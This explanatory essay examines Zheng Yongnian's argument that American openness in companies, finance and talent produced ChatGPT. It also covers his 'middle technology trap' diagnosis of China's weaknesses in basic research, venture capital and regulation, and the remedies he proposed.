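# Zheng Yongnian on why ChatGPT emerged in America and what China's innovation system lacked

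## Who is Zheng Yongnian, and what was China asking after ChatGPT appeared?

Zheng Yongnian (born 1962) is a political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and one of the best-known commentators on public affairs in mainland China. He argues that the United States leads in original technology because its companies, finance and universities are open to people and ideas from elsewhere, and that China applies technology well but creates too little of it. He was already arguing for openness before the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT gave his rather abstract argument a concrete example, and in the first months of 2023 many Chinese engineers, officials and journalists asked why an American company had built it and a Chinese one had not.

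Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular product in view. Zero-to-one innovation means creating a technology or idea that did not exist before, while improving it, scaling it up and selling it is called "one to ten" or sometimes "one to a hundred". Introducing an October 2025 conversation with the scientist Chenjian Li, the Hoover Institution drew the usual contrast between American zero-to-one work, which grows from the grassroots out of decades of basic research, and China's traditional focus on scaling things up with government support. Venture capital is investment in young, risky companies in return for a share of ownership, and it can fund the years between a research result and a product that sells.

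Basic research and zero-to-one innovation differ somewhat, though people in this debate often treat them as the same thing. A company can go from zero to one by combining known parts in a new way, and plenty of basic research never leads to a product.

### Zheng's career and standing

Zheng earned his first two degrees in political science at Peking University, taught there for two years, and went to Princeton in 1990, where he finished a doctorate in 1995. His early research dealt with Chinese nationalism and relations between Beijing and the provinces, and he later studied globalisation and information technology. He worked outside China for most of the next two decades. He joined the East Asian Institute, a think tank at the National University of Singapore, in 1997, moved to the University of Nottingham in 2005, and returned to Singapore as the institute's director in 2008. He resigned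 in 2020 after a staff member accused him of sexual harassment. He denied the accusation. In November of that year, the university concluded that he had touched a subordinate without her consent.

He moved to Shenzhen in September 2020 and became founding director of the university's Institute for International Affairs. In 2024 he became founding dean of the university's School of Public Policy. He also chairs the academic committee of the Institute of Public Policy at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou. That post appears in his byline for *数智时代的知识变革与知识创新* (Zheng, 2025), a speech on AI and the creation of knowledge.

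Zheng explains technology as a political scientist and is not an authority on language models. In *The Rise of Great Nations*, a 2006 documentary series by the state broadcaster CCTV, he argued that a great power's strength lies in its domestic institutions and that its power abroad merely extends them. Someone who believes this will ask about the universities, investors and immigration rules behind a successful chatbot, and will have less to say about how the engineers trained it.

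Zheng has written a column for the Singapore newspaper *Lianhe Zaobao* since 2002, and Pekingnology, the newsletter that published *Zheng Yongnian on Openness, Market of ideas, and Scientific Innovation*, describes him as one of the highest-profile commentators inside China. The best evidence of his influence on policy is a 2023 special issue of the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* devoted to his concept of the "middle technology trap", in which a country absorbs technology well but never reaches the frontier. The issue's stated aim was to support official decisions, and the publicity department of the Communist Party's Shenzhen committee funded his own article in it. His ideas are therefore part of official policy discussion, though this doesn't show that anyone in Beijing acted on his advice.

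According to Pekingnology, Zheng tends to take up a new Party slogan early, embrace it in public and fill it with his own content. His speech of 8 December 2022 is a good example. The Party had just adopted the phrase "Chinese path to modernization", and it has long credited its revolution to "three magic weapons", among them armed struggle. Zheng proposed three new ones for modernization (reform, openness and innovation) and called openness the most important. He then mocked people who say that when the West opens to China both sides win, and when the West closes its doors China "wins twice". Someone who reads only the slogans will miss that the speech uses loyal language to make a fairly sharp attack on technological nationalism.

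### The shock of early 2023

ChatGPT generates text in reply to ordinary written requests. Mackenzie (2023), in *生成式人工智能的惊人进展引发惊讶和担忧*, described its developer, OpenAI, as a small but well-funded company at the time. Shen (2023) wrote in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* that ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release and 100 million monthly users within two months.

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in mainland China or Hong Kong, which the Hong Kong-based journalist Nicholas Gordon (2023) regretted in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. ‘arms race’*. Zhang Xiangyu, who led basic research at the Chinese computer-vision company Megvii, was still trying it out every day, and he found that it handled long conversations far better than he had expected. His remarks appeared in a February report by Wenhui Daily (2023), whose reporters thought China's technology companies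 looked somewhat unprepared. Baidu was promising a chatbot for March, Alibaba was testing one with its own staff, and Tencent would say only that research was under way. At the end of February, there was still no Chinese equivalent on the market.

This stung because China had looked so strong on paper. In May 2023, Shan and Chua, researchers at Zheng's old institute in Singapore, reported in *China's Research and Development in Artificial Intelligence* that China ranked first in the world for AI papers and patent applications, and in the top three for citations and patents granted. It came second in the most innovative research, with a significant gap to close. The government also aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and OODA Loop cites this goal alongside ChatGPT's rise to explain why the chatbot raised eyebrows in China.

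Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, identifies two Chinese anxieties about ChatGPT, one about losing ground to the United States and the other about what such a program might do to ideological control at home. Some Chinese researchers spoke of a "chokehold", the usual term for foreign control of a technology that China cannot yet replace. The term normally refers to advanced chips, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT*, applied it to the chatbot itself.

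The gap closed quickly, at least in the number of products. By November 2023, Shen could count more than 100 large Chinese models. That speed suggests that a lack of skill alone doesn't explain why no Chinese company had gone first.

### Other answers to the same question

The best-known answer in English was political. In *Why China Didn't Invent ChatGPT*, published in the *New York Times* on 17 February 2023, the columnist Li Yuan (2023) recalled that a few years earlier China had seemed about to challenge American dominance, with plentiful data, ambitious entrepreneurs, able scientists and helpful policies. She blamed censorship and state pressure on private companies for the change. According to the subheading of the reprint in Singapore's *Straits Times*, *Why China didn't invent ChatGPT* (2023), technology entrepreneurs were asking whether the country had become less friendly to innovation.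 The economist Stephen Roach (2023) argued that because language models are trained on text, a state that restricts text limits itself to "small language models".

Roach's version seems too strong, because nothing obliged a Chinese laboratory to train only on text that Chinese censors had approved. Censorship explains much better why a company would hesitate to release a program whose answers it cannot fully control, which supports Yuan's point about pressure on companies. Both pieces assume that breakthroughs come from free markets, free speech and democracy. Matt Sheehan (2023) had called this assumption conventional wisdom a month earlier in *How China Became an Innovation Powerhouse*, an essay about how much China had innovated without these conditions. Europe and Japan, which have all three, had not produced ChatGPT either.

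Inside China, the more common complaint was about money and patience. The South China Morning Post reported that some researchers blamed a lack of vision and fundamental research. One of them, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University, had told a Chinese newspaper that no Chinese company was investing heavily in fundamental research and that "no one is doing the step from 0 to 1". Liang's comment, which was specifically about ChatGPT, is very close to Zheng Yongnian's diagnosis and uses the same words. The zero-to-one complaint was widespread in early 2023, so Zheng deserves no special credit for it.

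This view was also within the bounds of official debate. On 21 February the Politburo held a study session on strengthening basic research. Two weeks later the science minister, Wang Zhigang, answered questions about basic research and ChatGPT, as reported in Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023). Wang pointed out that basic research had taken more than 6 percent of national research spending for four years running and was growing faster than the total. But he also conceded that such work has unclear paths, uncertain methods and a high failure rate, and that China needed a climate in which scientists could fail, or labour for years unnoticed, without being punished.

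As early as December 2022, a blogger offered a simple commercial reason why Chinese companies in particular might underinvest, in 01.me's *What is hindering domestic teams from researching products like ChatGPT?* (2022). Chinese companies have trouble expanding abroad and sell mostly at home, in a market much smaller than the American and European ones combined. Development costs about the same however many customers there are, so an American cloud company has more profit left over for good salaries and for research that may not pay off for years. On this account, Chinese companies could underinvest even if they didn't lack vision or courage.

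Xiang Changhe, a commentator on international affairs writing for the news site Huanqiu, drew almost the opposite lesson. His article *从ChatGPT看美国的科技创新机制* began by deploring American bullying abroad and misgovernment at home, then warned readers not to underestimate American innovation. Xiang traced that innovation to direction from the top: the president's science adviser, the White House science office, a cabinet-level science council dating from the 1990s, and very large federal research budgets. This explanation suits a state that already plans its science from the top. Federal money does support much of the science that American companies draw on, but no White House committee decided to build ChatGPT, and Xiang's other example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, came from a laboratory in London, though Google owned it.

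All of these explanations compare whole countries, so they don't explain why Google, which had every American advantage, still had to rush out a preview of its own chatbot, Bard, after ChatGPT's success. Zhang and colleagues, whose lead author worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, looked instead at OpenAI itself. They found that ChatGPT was an incremental step from OpenAI's earlier products but a breakthrough compared with anything its competitors had. They attributed it to OpenAI's sense of mission, a flat organisation built around projects, and a financing scheme that limited what investors could earn. That limit fits oddly with the usual praise of American venture capital, which attracts investors with the chance of a huge return.

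In May 2023, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese internet company 360, told Zhang and Yang in *环球时报专访AI业内人士* that he wanted to ask ChatGPT's makers two questions. The first was why they had stuck to their path when the market responded coolly to the first two GPT models. The second was how they had got from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 by training on only 100,000 questions, when by his account many companies had used several million and got poor results. He suspected that the answer to the second question was their most closely held secret.

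An interviewee in Asterisk's *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, who had helped review 26 Chinese language models, argued that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT owed less to size than to InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human input to make a model more useful and less toxic. The interviewee saw this as the kind of innovation missing in China. Chinese laboratories had tended to commit money and people to a GPT-3-style project only after someone else had shown that it could work. This is probably the most persuasive version of the complaint that China lacks zero-to-one innovation, because it names something specific that nobody in China had done.

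People in China were still asking the question in 2024, and by then it also covered Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Liu Dongmei, Party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development, a government research institute, addressed it that year in an interview with China Daily. She granted that American companies led in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that others build on. She thought China had started late and was catching up strongly, but had to solve several key problems before it could take the lead.

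### Where Zheng's answer can be found

No 2023 commentary by Zheng on ChatGPT has turned up, so his answer has to come from other texts with firm dates. He described America's "three open systems" in a speech at a science forum on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT's release. In the part that Pekingnology translated, he never mentions the chatbot. He was explaining American strength in general, so applying his explanation to ChatGPT is an inference, though a natural one.

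His main text from 2023 is the *Bulletin* article *Strategies for China to Overcome the “Middle Technology Trap”* (Zheng, 2023), which he revised that October. Its opening sections cover supply chains, technology transfer and American export controls. A year later, *世界湾区中的粤港澳大湾区* (Zheng and He, 2024) applied the same ideas to the region around Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Guangzhou.

Zheng mentioned ChatGPT by name in an early 2025 interview, Huanqiu's *对话郑永年*, prompted by the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said he had used ChatGPT himself and described it as one of the models that had given America a monopoly. In March 2025 he told the Global Times that China "already has 'zero to one' originality", although his 2023 article had put the lack of it first in a list of China's weaknesses. In his most recent statement, a speech of 23 August 2026 published as Huxiu's *郑永年：中美如何走出经济失衡？*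 (2026), he still credits America with the advantage in basic research and finance, and China with the advantage in turning technology into products.

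## Why did Zheng think America could produce ChatGPT?

Zheng thought America was good at original technology because it took in talented people from everywhere, let them argue with each other, and sold what they made to most of the world. He set out this view most fully on 8 December 2022 at the Greater Bay Area Science Forum, where he said that "without openness, there is no innovation". He named the three open systems (companies; finance; and science, education and talent) in a single sentence there and explained only the third. Most of the detail on companies and finance comes from his 2023 article on the middle technology trap.

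### How openness is supposed to lead to inventions

In the speech, which Pekingnology translated, Zheng gave two mechanisms while explaining why the Soviet Union fell behind. One is the "market of ideas", his term for open argument among people of different civilisations, cultures and ideologies, which he thinks produces new science. The Soviet Union imported plenty of Western technology early on, but without a market of ideas, he argues, it slowly lost the incentive to innovate. On this view, access to foreign journals is not enough. This is consistent with his advice to China in 2023, when he called exchanges with foreign universities the most effective way to get new scientific ideas.

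The other mechanism is that a larger market makes it easier to recover the cost of research. Suppose a new chip costs $10 billion to develop and brings in $20 of profit per customer. A company with 400 million customers makes $8 billion and loses money. With a billion customers, it makes $20 billion and can pay for the next chip. Zheng said that the Soviet Union could sell only to its Warsaw Pact allies and a few developing countries such as Vietnam and India, so its research never paid for itself.

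In 2023, Zheng used the same reasoning to answer the American charge that China had stolen US technology. He argued that Western companies sold their older technology to China and spent the returns on developing something better, which would mean that Chinese customers helped pay for the American lead.

Zheng treats both mechanisms as benefits of openness, but only the market of ideas obviously depends on it. A very large country might repay its researchers from domestic sales even if its laboratories employed almost no foreigners. Openness also doesn't guarantee a large market, since a small, cosmopolitan country could have plenty of debate but very few customers.

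### Companies, finance and talent

Zheng calls companies open when they rely on each other. He wrote in 2023 that since the 1980s American companies have kept the design or the most valuable parts of a product for themselves and bought the rest from other companies around the world. This puts every supplier under pressure, because when one component improves, the makers of the others have to keep up. He thinks American companies would take a monopoly if they could, and he credits antitrust law with stopping them. His example is Microsoft, which the government first wanted to break up and then made to open up instead.

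Finance connects research with products. According to Zheng, American universities have trained many people who understand both technology and finance, and these people go into venture capital, where they can judge which research might become a product that sells. Traditional banks can't easily take on that sort of risk. Venture capital can take 8 to 15 years or longer to pay off. Zheng calls it the "protagonist" of the American market for applied technology. He also thinks private donors and investors have tied American universities more closely to industry than European ones.

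The talent system matters most for basic research. Zheng said in the speech that America paid little attention to basic research before the Second World War, and that European scientists, including Albert Einstein, did much to build it up. During the Cold War, America drew on people who had left the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. He complained that America now competes with China using talent from all over the world, including China. In the 2023 article, he adds that such people need a decent salary, academic freedom and officials who leave them alone once they arrive. He says some Western professors call themselves "anarchists", by which he means only that they don't want much government interference.

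### The historical cases

Zheng drew mostly on history, beginning with China's. Citing the historian Joseph Needham, he said that China led the world in technology under the Tang and especially the Song dynasty. Ming and Qing rulers then closed the country while Europe went through the Age of Discovery and the Industrial Revolution. China missed the first wave of industrialisation, and catching up was extremely hard. He granted that China built the basics of an independent industrial system between 1958 and 1978, though with painful consequences, but said that it completed its industrialisation only after opening up again. Even the nuclear weapons and satellite of the Mao years depended heavily on Western-educated scientists such as the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen.

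Closure is only one possible explanation for China's decline. Needham himself put much of the blame on a bureaucratic state that kept merchants weak, which would have held China back even if its ports had been open.

Zheng uses the Soviet Union as his example of a country that tried to innovate alone. It put the whole state behind science and did well at first, especially in military technology, but this drained the rest of the economy. In Pekingnology's translation, he says the Soviet Union could put a man on the moon but couldn't solve simple problems of daily life. The Soviet Union never put a man on the moon, but the contrast is still fair.

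He concluded that the world has room for only one system of technology, which he compared to a mountain that every civilisation has helped to build. America has held the mountain since the Second World War. In this picture, the chokehold keeps China from climbing higher, and "decoupling", the separation of the two countries' technology systems, would push China off.

His third case is America itself. He asked whether America was strong because of its democratic and liberal institutions, and answered that it was already strong before they took their present form. He is right about the chronology, since America was the world's largest industrial economy by 1900, when most women and most Black southerners could not vote.

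It's less clear that America was open at the time, because it was fairly closed to foreign goods. Zheng himself wrote in 2023 that Alexander Hamilton and other early politicians protected American industry until it had matured, and that the country opened up fully only afterwards. America also barred Chinese labourers from 1882 until 1943, though it welcomed a great many Europeans in those years.

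The larger problem is that three cases can't separate the effect of openness from the effects of everything else that differed. America was rich and had a huge home market. The Soviet Union was poorer, had a planned economy and spent heavily on its military. State money is especially hard to rule out, because Zheng gives it a large role too. In his 2023 article, he identifies *Science: The Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report by the engineer Vannevar Bush, as the turning point for American basic research. After the report, the federal government put large sums into research on grounds of national security. The refugees from Europe had arrived only a few years earlier, so either they or the money could explain most of what followed. Zheng names open talent policies and free exchange of ideas as the main reason without explaining how he ruled out the money.

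China before and after 1978 is a better comparison because it's the same country, but China allowed private business in the same years that it let in foreign companies. Together, the cases are decent evidence that closing a country harms it, but much weaker evidence that openness puts a country in the lead, because many open countries don't lead in any field.

### ChatGPT as a test case

Neither the speech nor the 2023 article applies the three systems to ChatGPT, so the connections drawn below are a test of Zheng's theory rather than part of it.

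In June 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the neural-network design that OpenAI, a much smaller company, used to build ChatGPT. According to a timeline on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2023), OpenAI released its first GPT model a year after Google's publication. Google released its language model, BERT, in November 2018, and most researchers in the field built on BERT, while OpenAI stuck with GPT.

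Google's publication of the transformer paper fits Zheng's picture of open companies, but not his explanation of their openness, because no antitrust ruling made Google publish and the transformer wasn't a component in anybody's supply chain. A bigger problem is that a researcher in Beijing could read the paper as easily as one in San Francisco, so open publication helps explain why somebody built ChatGPT but not why an American company did.

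The movement of people between companies explains more. AMiner, a Chinese research-data service, profiled the team's 87 members in its *ChatGPT team background research report* (2023) and found that ten had come from Google. Most of the others had worked at well-known technology companies such as Facebook, Nvidia and DeepMind. Engineers who change jobs bring knowledge that never gets into papers, such as which experiments failed.

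OpenAI's funding fits about half of Zheng's description. According to SUFE, a finance university in Shanghai, OpenAI's founders in 2015 included Elon Musk, Sam Altman of the start-up investor Y Combinator and the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. They are the kind of people Zheng had in mind, with experience in both technology and finance. But OpenAI started as a nonprofit funded by donations, and its largest backer was Microsoft, which put in $1 billion in 2019. Neither the donations nor Microsoft's money was venture capital. OpenAI's backers were patient, though, since seven years passed between its founding and ChatGPT.

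Microsoft's role also supports the argument about market size, because the company could hope to earn its money back by selling AI to cloud customers around the world. The blogger at 01.me gave a similar commercial explanation in December 2022. The market didn't have to include China, though, and OpenAI left China out when it opened GPT-3 to the general public in November 2021.

Of Zheng's explanations, talent fits the evidence best. Fourteen members of the ChatGPT team had studied at Stanford, ten at Berkeley, seven at MIT and five at Cambridge. Three had taken their first degrees at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and were the kind of people Zheng complained about losing. AMiner's counts don't give the share of immigrants, because a degree doesn't show where someone grew up. But Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, had come from the Soviet Union by way of Israel and Canada,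 and most of the transformer's eight inventors came from outside the United States.

Zheng's division of labour between universities and companies is less convincing. He says universities do basic research, which isn't capital-intensive, and companies spend heavily to turn it into products. But the transformer came from a company, and in January 2020 OpenAI, also a company, found that a language model's abilities depend strongly on its size and the amount of training data. This was the kind of new general knowledge that basic research is supposed to produce, and OpenAI needed a lot of computing power to find it.

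OpenAI has also become much less open since then, which looks odd if openness is the source of American strength. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or training method. It has since released some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but not its best models.

Zheng can reasonably reply that openness produces the invention and the owner then closes the model to profit from it. He already expected companies to seek monopolies unless a government stops them. In his early 2025 interview with the commentary outlet Xiakedao, which Huanqiu carried, he said that models like ChatGPT had let America charge whatever it wanted, and he contrasted this with science, where people publish, check each other's work and improve on it.

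But this reply exposes a conflict between his two mechanisms. Ideas spread best when nobody owns them, while investors want something competitors can't copy. Microsoft might have funded much less research if it had expected OpenAI to give everything away.

### Does a market of ideas need political freedom?

Zheng's view that innovation needs openness but not democracy is convenient for someone speaking at an official forum in China, though that doesn't make it wrong. In his 2023 article, he does call for a "free market for ideas" in basic research, and warns that developing countries can't keep improving their technology if they don't give their own researchers free space for thought. He doesn't explain how a state can give scientists this freedom while refusing it to everyone else.

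The Soviet record suggests that a state can restrict political debate and still produce good science, at least for a while and in some subjects. Soviet mathematicians and physicists did superb work, but genetics collapsed after Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose opponents lost their jobs and in some cases their lives. More contact with foreigners would not have saved them. Zheng blames the Soviet failure on closure to the outside world and leaves out the state's punishment of dissent at home, which seems at least as important for a market of ideas. Language models make it even harder to separate scientific debate from political debate, because a chatbot can produce text on politics as readily as on physics. The censorship explanation is strongest here.

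Sheehan's account gives Zheng some support, because the Chinese innovation it describes took place while the government was tightening its controls. Sheehan attributed that innovation to a big, semi-protected home market, close links with foreign researchers and companies, and heavy investment of money, people and equipment in promising fields. He also thought America should learn to accept some waste when it tries to upgrade its technology.

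The foreign ties support Zheng's theory, but the semi-protected market doesn't. In Sheehan's account, China gained from being open to foreign knowledge and partly closed to foreign competitors, rather like Hamilton's America. Heavy investment depends more on a country's wealth or determination than on its openness. Zheng and Sheehan agree that a country can innovate without liberal democracy, but openness matters much less in Sheehan's explanation.

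### America since 2025

America has since begun to weaken some of the things that Zheng praised. By July 2025 Stephen Roach, who had stressed Chinese censorship two years earlier, was arguing that basic research would decide the AI race and that China had the long-run advantage, according to a China Daily summary on Huanqiu. He cited an assessment by the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the Trump administration planned to cut federal spending on basic research by 34 percent in fiscal 2026, from $45 billion to $30 billion, which would have returned it to its 2002 level.

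Congress rejected most of that plan. The White House had asked to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, but the spending law Congress passed in January 2026 cut it by a few percent. In any case, a country can spend less on science and remain just as open, so budget cuts mostly test the rival theory that American strength comes from federal money.

Immigration limits are a more direct test of Zheng's theory. In September 2025, a presidential proclamation put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for workers outside the country. The H-1B is the main visa for skilled foreign workers. The order was to last a year unless the president extended it. A leading AI company can afford the fee for a researcher it wants, but universities and new start-ups often can't, and many of the people who later join the leading companies begin at these places.

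If Zheng is right, the damage from the recent limits will take years to show. ChatGPT came out more than five years after the transformer paper, and many of the people behind both had moved to America long before. So America's strength in AI in 2026 is weak evidence of what the limits will do.

China might benefit sooner. Zheng said in 2022 that most Chinese who studied in America had stayed there, and he asked how China could compete if it couldn't attract talent from around the world. American visa rules could drive some of that talent to China, as happened with Qian Xuesen. In 1950, American officials revoked his security clearance because they suspected him of communism, and they kept him under partial house arrest for years. They let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme.

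## What did Zheng say China lacked, and what remedy did he propose?

On 14 March 2023, Zheng gave his view of China's annual parliamentary session in the Global Times article *Leap from applied technology to innovative technology key to realizing high-quality development* (2023). He said he had "full confidence in the new government", and he wanted China to move from applying technology to creating it. By November he was using the term "middle technology trap" for what might prevent this shift.

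### The middle technology trap

Zheng's term, the "middle-technology trap", echoes the "middle-income trap", which the World Bank coined in 2007 for countries that escape poverty and then stop catching up with rich ones. In its *2024年世界发展报告* (2024), the bank argues that such a country must change course twice, first by bringing in foreign technology and then by innovating itself. Zheng warned China about the middle-income trap as early as 2019, in an analysis translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank. His own term appeared in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences* in November 2023, and Nurmamat, in *Amid US tech war, is China stuck in a middle-technology trap?*, credits him with publishing the concept. The idea wasn't entirely new, since the economists Antonio Andreoni and Fiona Tregenna had written in 2020 about a "middle-income technology trap" in China, Brazil and South Africa.

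As Zheng describes it, a poor country with cheap labour takes over mature industries from richer countries and grows quickly by copying. Once the gains from copying run out, growth stalls unless its companies can improve the technology they have or invent their own. The trap becomes harder to escape as the country approaches the technological frontier, because scientists may leave for better jobs abroad and richer countries may restrict exports to a close rival.

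Zheng placed Chinese applied technology at four to seven on a scale of one to ten. He thought China depended on foreigners for many core components, lacked zero-to-one inventions, and led the world only in scattered fields. The rating is his judgment, and it hides large differences between industries. In 2023, China was at or near the top in batteries and solar panels but far behind in the machines that make advanced chips. Lai and Meng (2023) reached a similar conclusion in a companion article, *Empirical analysis for China’s middle-technology status*. They saw "ambushes ahead", meaning technology blockades, and "pursuing troops behind", meaning poorer countries that compete on price.

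Zheng wants China to escape the trap by both inventing new technologies and climbing from level seven to level ten in existing ones. A country can succeed at one without the other. Americans invented the integrated circuit, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips.

### What happens when one part is missing

In 2023 Zheng listed three conditions for escaping the trap: universities and institutes that can do basic research, companies that can turn it into technology, and an open financial system to pay for both. A year later Zheng and He called these a "troika", after a carriage drawn by three horses, and credited America's three open systems with supplying all of them. Zheng's main claim is that the three have to work together, and that innovation stops partway if one is missing.

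A country without basic research can still build excellent products from other people's discoveries, but it has to wait for those discoveries and risks losing access to them. Without applied technology conversion, research goes no further than a published paper. In a front-page article for the *Economic Daily* in November 2025, Zheng complained that many Chinese academics equate publishing papers with doing research, so the number of papers has soared while few lead to products.

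When finance is missing, an invention may leave the country. The best example comes from medicine. *以大科创体系“多轨并举”推动中国现代产业体系建设* (Zheng and Xu, 2025), a *Bulletin* article Zheng wrote with his university colleague Xu Lanmeng, cites figures showing that China's share of clinical trials started worldwide rose from 25 percent in 2019 to 39 percent in 2023. But foreign companies were buying up the results. AstraZeneca bought the Chinese biotech company Gracell in early 2024, and BioNTech agreed that November to buy Biotheus for $800 million up front. In 2024 Chinese companies were involved in nearly 30 percent of large drug companies' deals worth over $50 million, compared with none five years earlier.

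This evidence is weaker than it looks. Zheng and Xu blame slow drug approvals and the low prices China's public health insurance pays, as well as the shortage of risk capital, so better finance might not have kept these companies at home. A sale abroad also gives the Chinese founders and investors money they can put into the next company, so it isn't a pure loss.

### Universities and basic research

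Zheng's first request in 2023 was for the state to define basic research properly. He thought officials put most of the money into applied work because they didn't distinguish it clearly from basic research. He wanted universities and research institutes to lead, share laboratories, form networks across regions as European universities do, and recruit abroad as aggressively as Singapore does.

By 2025, he and Xu were complaining more specifically about "hats", Chinese academic slang for official talent titles, which largely determine what a researcher is worth to a university. Scholars chase quick publications to win a hat, and older scholars who already have one get most of the grants and help decide who gets the rest. Grants for young scientists usually last three years and exclude people over 35. Zheng and Xu contrast them with American and European schemes that fund researchers for five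 years, and suggest basing eligibility on years since the doctorate instead of age, so that someone who worked in industry first can still apply.

Official statistics fit his diagnosis. According to China's National Bureau of Statistics, basic research accounted for 6.9 percent of all research spending in 2024 and about 7 percent in 2025. That is up from about 5 percent a decade earlier, but the government had aimed for more than 8 percent by 2025. America's National Science Foundation put the American share at about 15 percent in 2022.

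The gap is real, but basic research's share also depends on how much a country spends on other research and development. Suppose a country spends $15 billion on basic research and $85 billion on developing products. If its companies then double their development budgets, the basic share falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent, even though spending on basic research hasn't changed. Something like this is probably true of China, which has an enormous manufacturing sector. In Guangdong, the province that includes Shenzhen, companies accounted for 87.1 percent of research spending in 2022 and universities for only 5.4 percent, according to figures Zheng and He cite.

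Spending a high share of research money on basic research doesn't guarantee original products either. France spends more than a fifth and did not produce ChatGPT. The figures also depend on how people label their work, and much of the cost of a large language model would probably count as development. At most, the figures show that China invests relatively little in the kind of work that sometimes leads to original technology many years later.

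### Why not use banks or state money?

Zheng called the lack of a venture capital system the biggest gap in Chinese technology. Banks can't fill it because they earn only interest when a start-up succeeds but can lose the whole loan when it fails. Suppose a bank lends $1 million to each of 20 start-ups for a year at 6 percent interest, and 15 fail and repay nothing. The other five repay $5.3 million in total, so the bank loses most of its $20 million. If an investor spent the same $20 million on a fifth of each company, 19 of the stakes could become worthless and the investor would still make a profit if the last company grew to be worth $200 million and that stake sold for $40 million.

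Another reason Chinese banks avoid start-ups is that they mainly serve state companies. Zheng says companies that need capital can't get it, while companies that don't need it have it pushed on them. He proposed many small state banks, judged by different standards from the large ones, and more private lenders for small technology companies. These would help a small company that already has sales much more than a laboratory with nothing to sell.

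Governments can afford to lose money, but Zheng thinks they struggle to justify such gambles. But in the same 2023 article, he suggested that state investment funds could still help if the government reformed their management to look beyond short-term returns. The funds could pay for university research and for turning its results into products, and they could bring private investors into new industries.

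That reform matters because the state already dominates the market. Zero2IPO, a Beijing research company, found that state-backed investors supplied well over 80 percent of the disclosed money going into Chinese private equity and venture funds in 2024. American start-ups raised about $209 billion that year, according to PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association, while most estimates for China ranged from $30 billion to $50 billion.

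Investment contracts are better evidence of how boldly fund managers invested than the state's high share of the funding. In 2024 the Financial Times reported a Shanghai law firm's estimate that more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals included redemption rights, which can oblige a company or its founder to buy back the investor's shares if, for example, the company fails to go public by a set date. These rights make the investment rather like a loan, which is what Zheng thought venture capital should avoid.

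The government has moved some way towards his position. In January 2025, China's cabinet told government funds not to judge managers only on a single project or year. In December, the government launched a national venture fund with a 20-year life. That should make funding more patient, but it also expands the state's already large role.

ChatGPT is an awkward example for the venture capital part of Zheng's diagnosis. Its largest backer was Microsoft, and China also had rich technology companies. Alibaba or Tencent could have paid for a similar project in 2020 without venture capital. They were unwilling to bet on one, and a larger venture capital market would not necessarily have changed that.

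### The 2025 remedy

In 2023 Zheng divided the work fairly rigidly between universities and companies, but two years later he and Xu loosened this division. They pointed out that in the 1950s American companies spent four times as much on research as universities did, and that laboratories such as Bell Labs did both basic and applied work. They wanted Chinese companies to build laboratories of this kind, as Huawei, Tencent and the drone maker DJI had begun to do.

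This is an improvement because it fits the fact that Google invented the transformer. Zheng and Xu also conceded that many older inventions, such as gunpowder, came from chance discoveries and that the science came later. But they still held that most applied technology since the Second World War has started with basic research.

Zheng and Xu wanted universities to carry on with curiosity-driven science alongside the company laboratories. Citing a 1959 article by the economist Richard Nelson, they argued that companies neglect research that benefits everybody and try to keep the rest to themselves. Researchers in both universities and companies would use AI to speed up their work. For that they would need data, which Zheng and Xu said Chinese regulation had broken up into isolated "islands".

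In 2023 Zheng said that China lacked original technology. By 2025 regulation had become a much larger part of his diagnosis. He and Xu wrote that year that China was producing a good deal of original technology in medicine, the internet and AI, but that excessive or badly designed rules kept it from reaching the market. More money for basic research would do little to solve that regulatory problem.

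They proposed special innovation zones, modelled on the special economic zones that opened China to foreign business after 1978. Reforms that have to pass through every ministry tend to emerge piecemeal, so Beijing would give one place or industry a whole package of powers at once. Shenzhen's Nanshan district could try looser rules for AI, and Guangzhou, which has many hospitals, could do the same for medicine. Private venture capital would get more freedom inside the zones. If the experiment worked, other places could copy it.

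The old zones are an encouraging precedent, but they mostly tested foreign investment and private business. A zone for AI would have to relax controls on data, and perhaps on what a chatbot may tell its users. Beijing is likely to be much more reluctant to loosen those controls than it was to loosen factory permits.

### Shenzhen, Hong Kong and the Greater Bay Area

Zheng thinks China could put the troika together soonest in the Greater Bay Area, which consists of Hong Kong, Macau and nine cities in Guangdong, including Shenzhen and Guangzhou. Hong Kong has strong universities and an international financial centre, and the factories around Shenzhen can turn a prototype into a product very quickly.

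Zheng and He acknowledged the region's weaknesses. It had 20 universities in the QS world rankings, against 70 around New York and 34 around Tokyo. Guangdong had 11 of China's 254 national key laboratories devoted to academic disciplines, while Beijing had 79. The region's cities competed for the same industries, and moving research money or equipment across the border with Hong Kong was slow. They also thought that Hong Kong's financial strength had done little for technology in the rest of the region.

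They proposed easier visas and a special card for foreign scientists, open university admissions across the region, and shared rules for research funds and equipment. Zheng had suggested in 2023 that China should have two financial centres. Shanghai would keep the ordinary economy stable, and the Greater Bay Area would compete with Wall Street.

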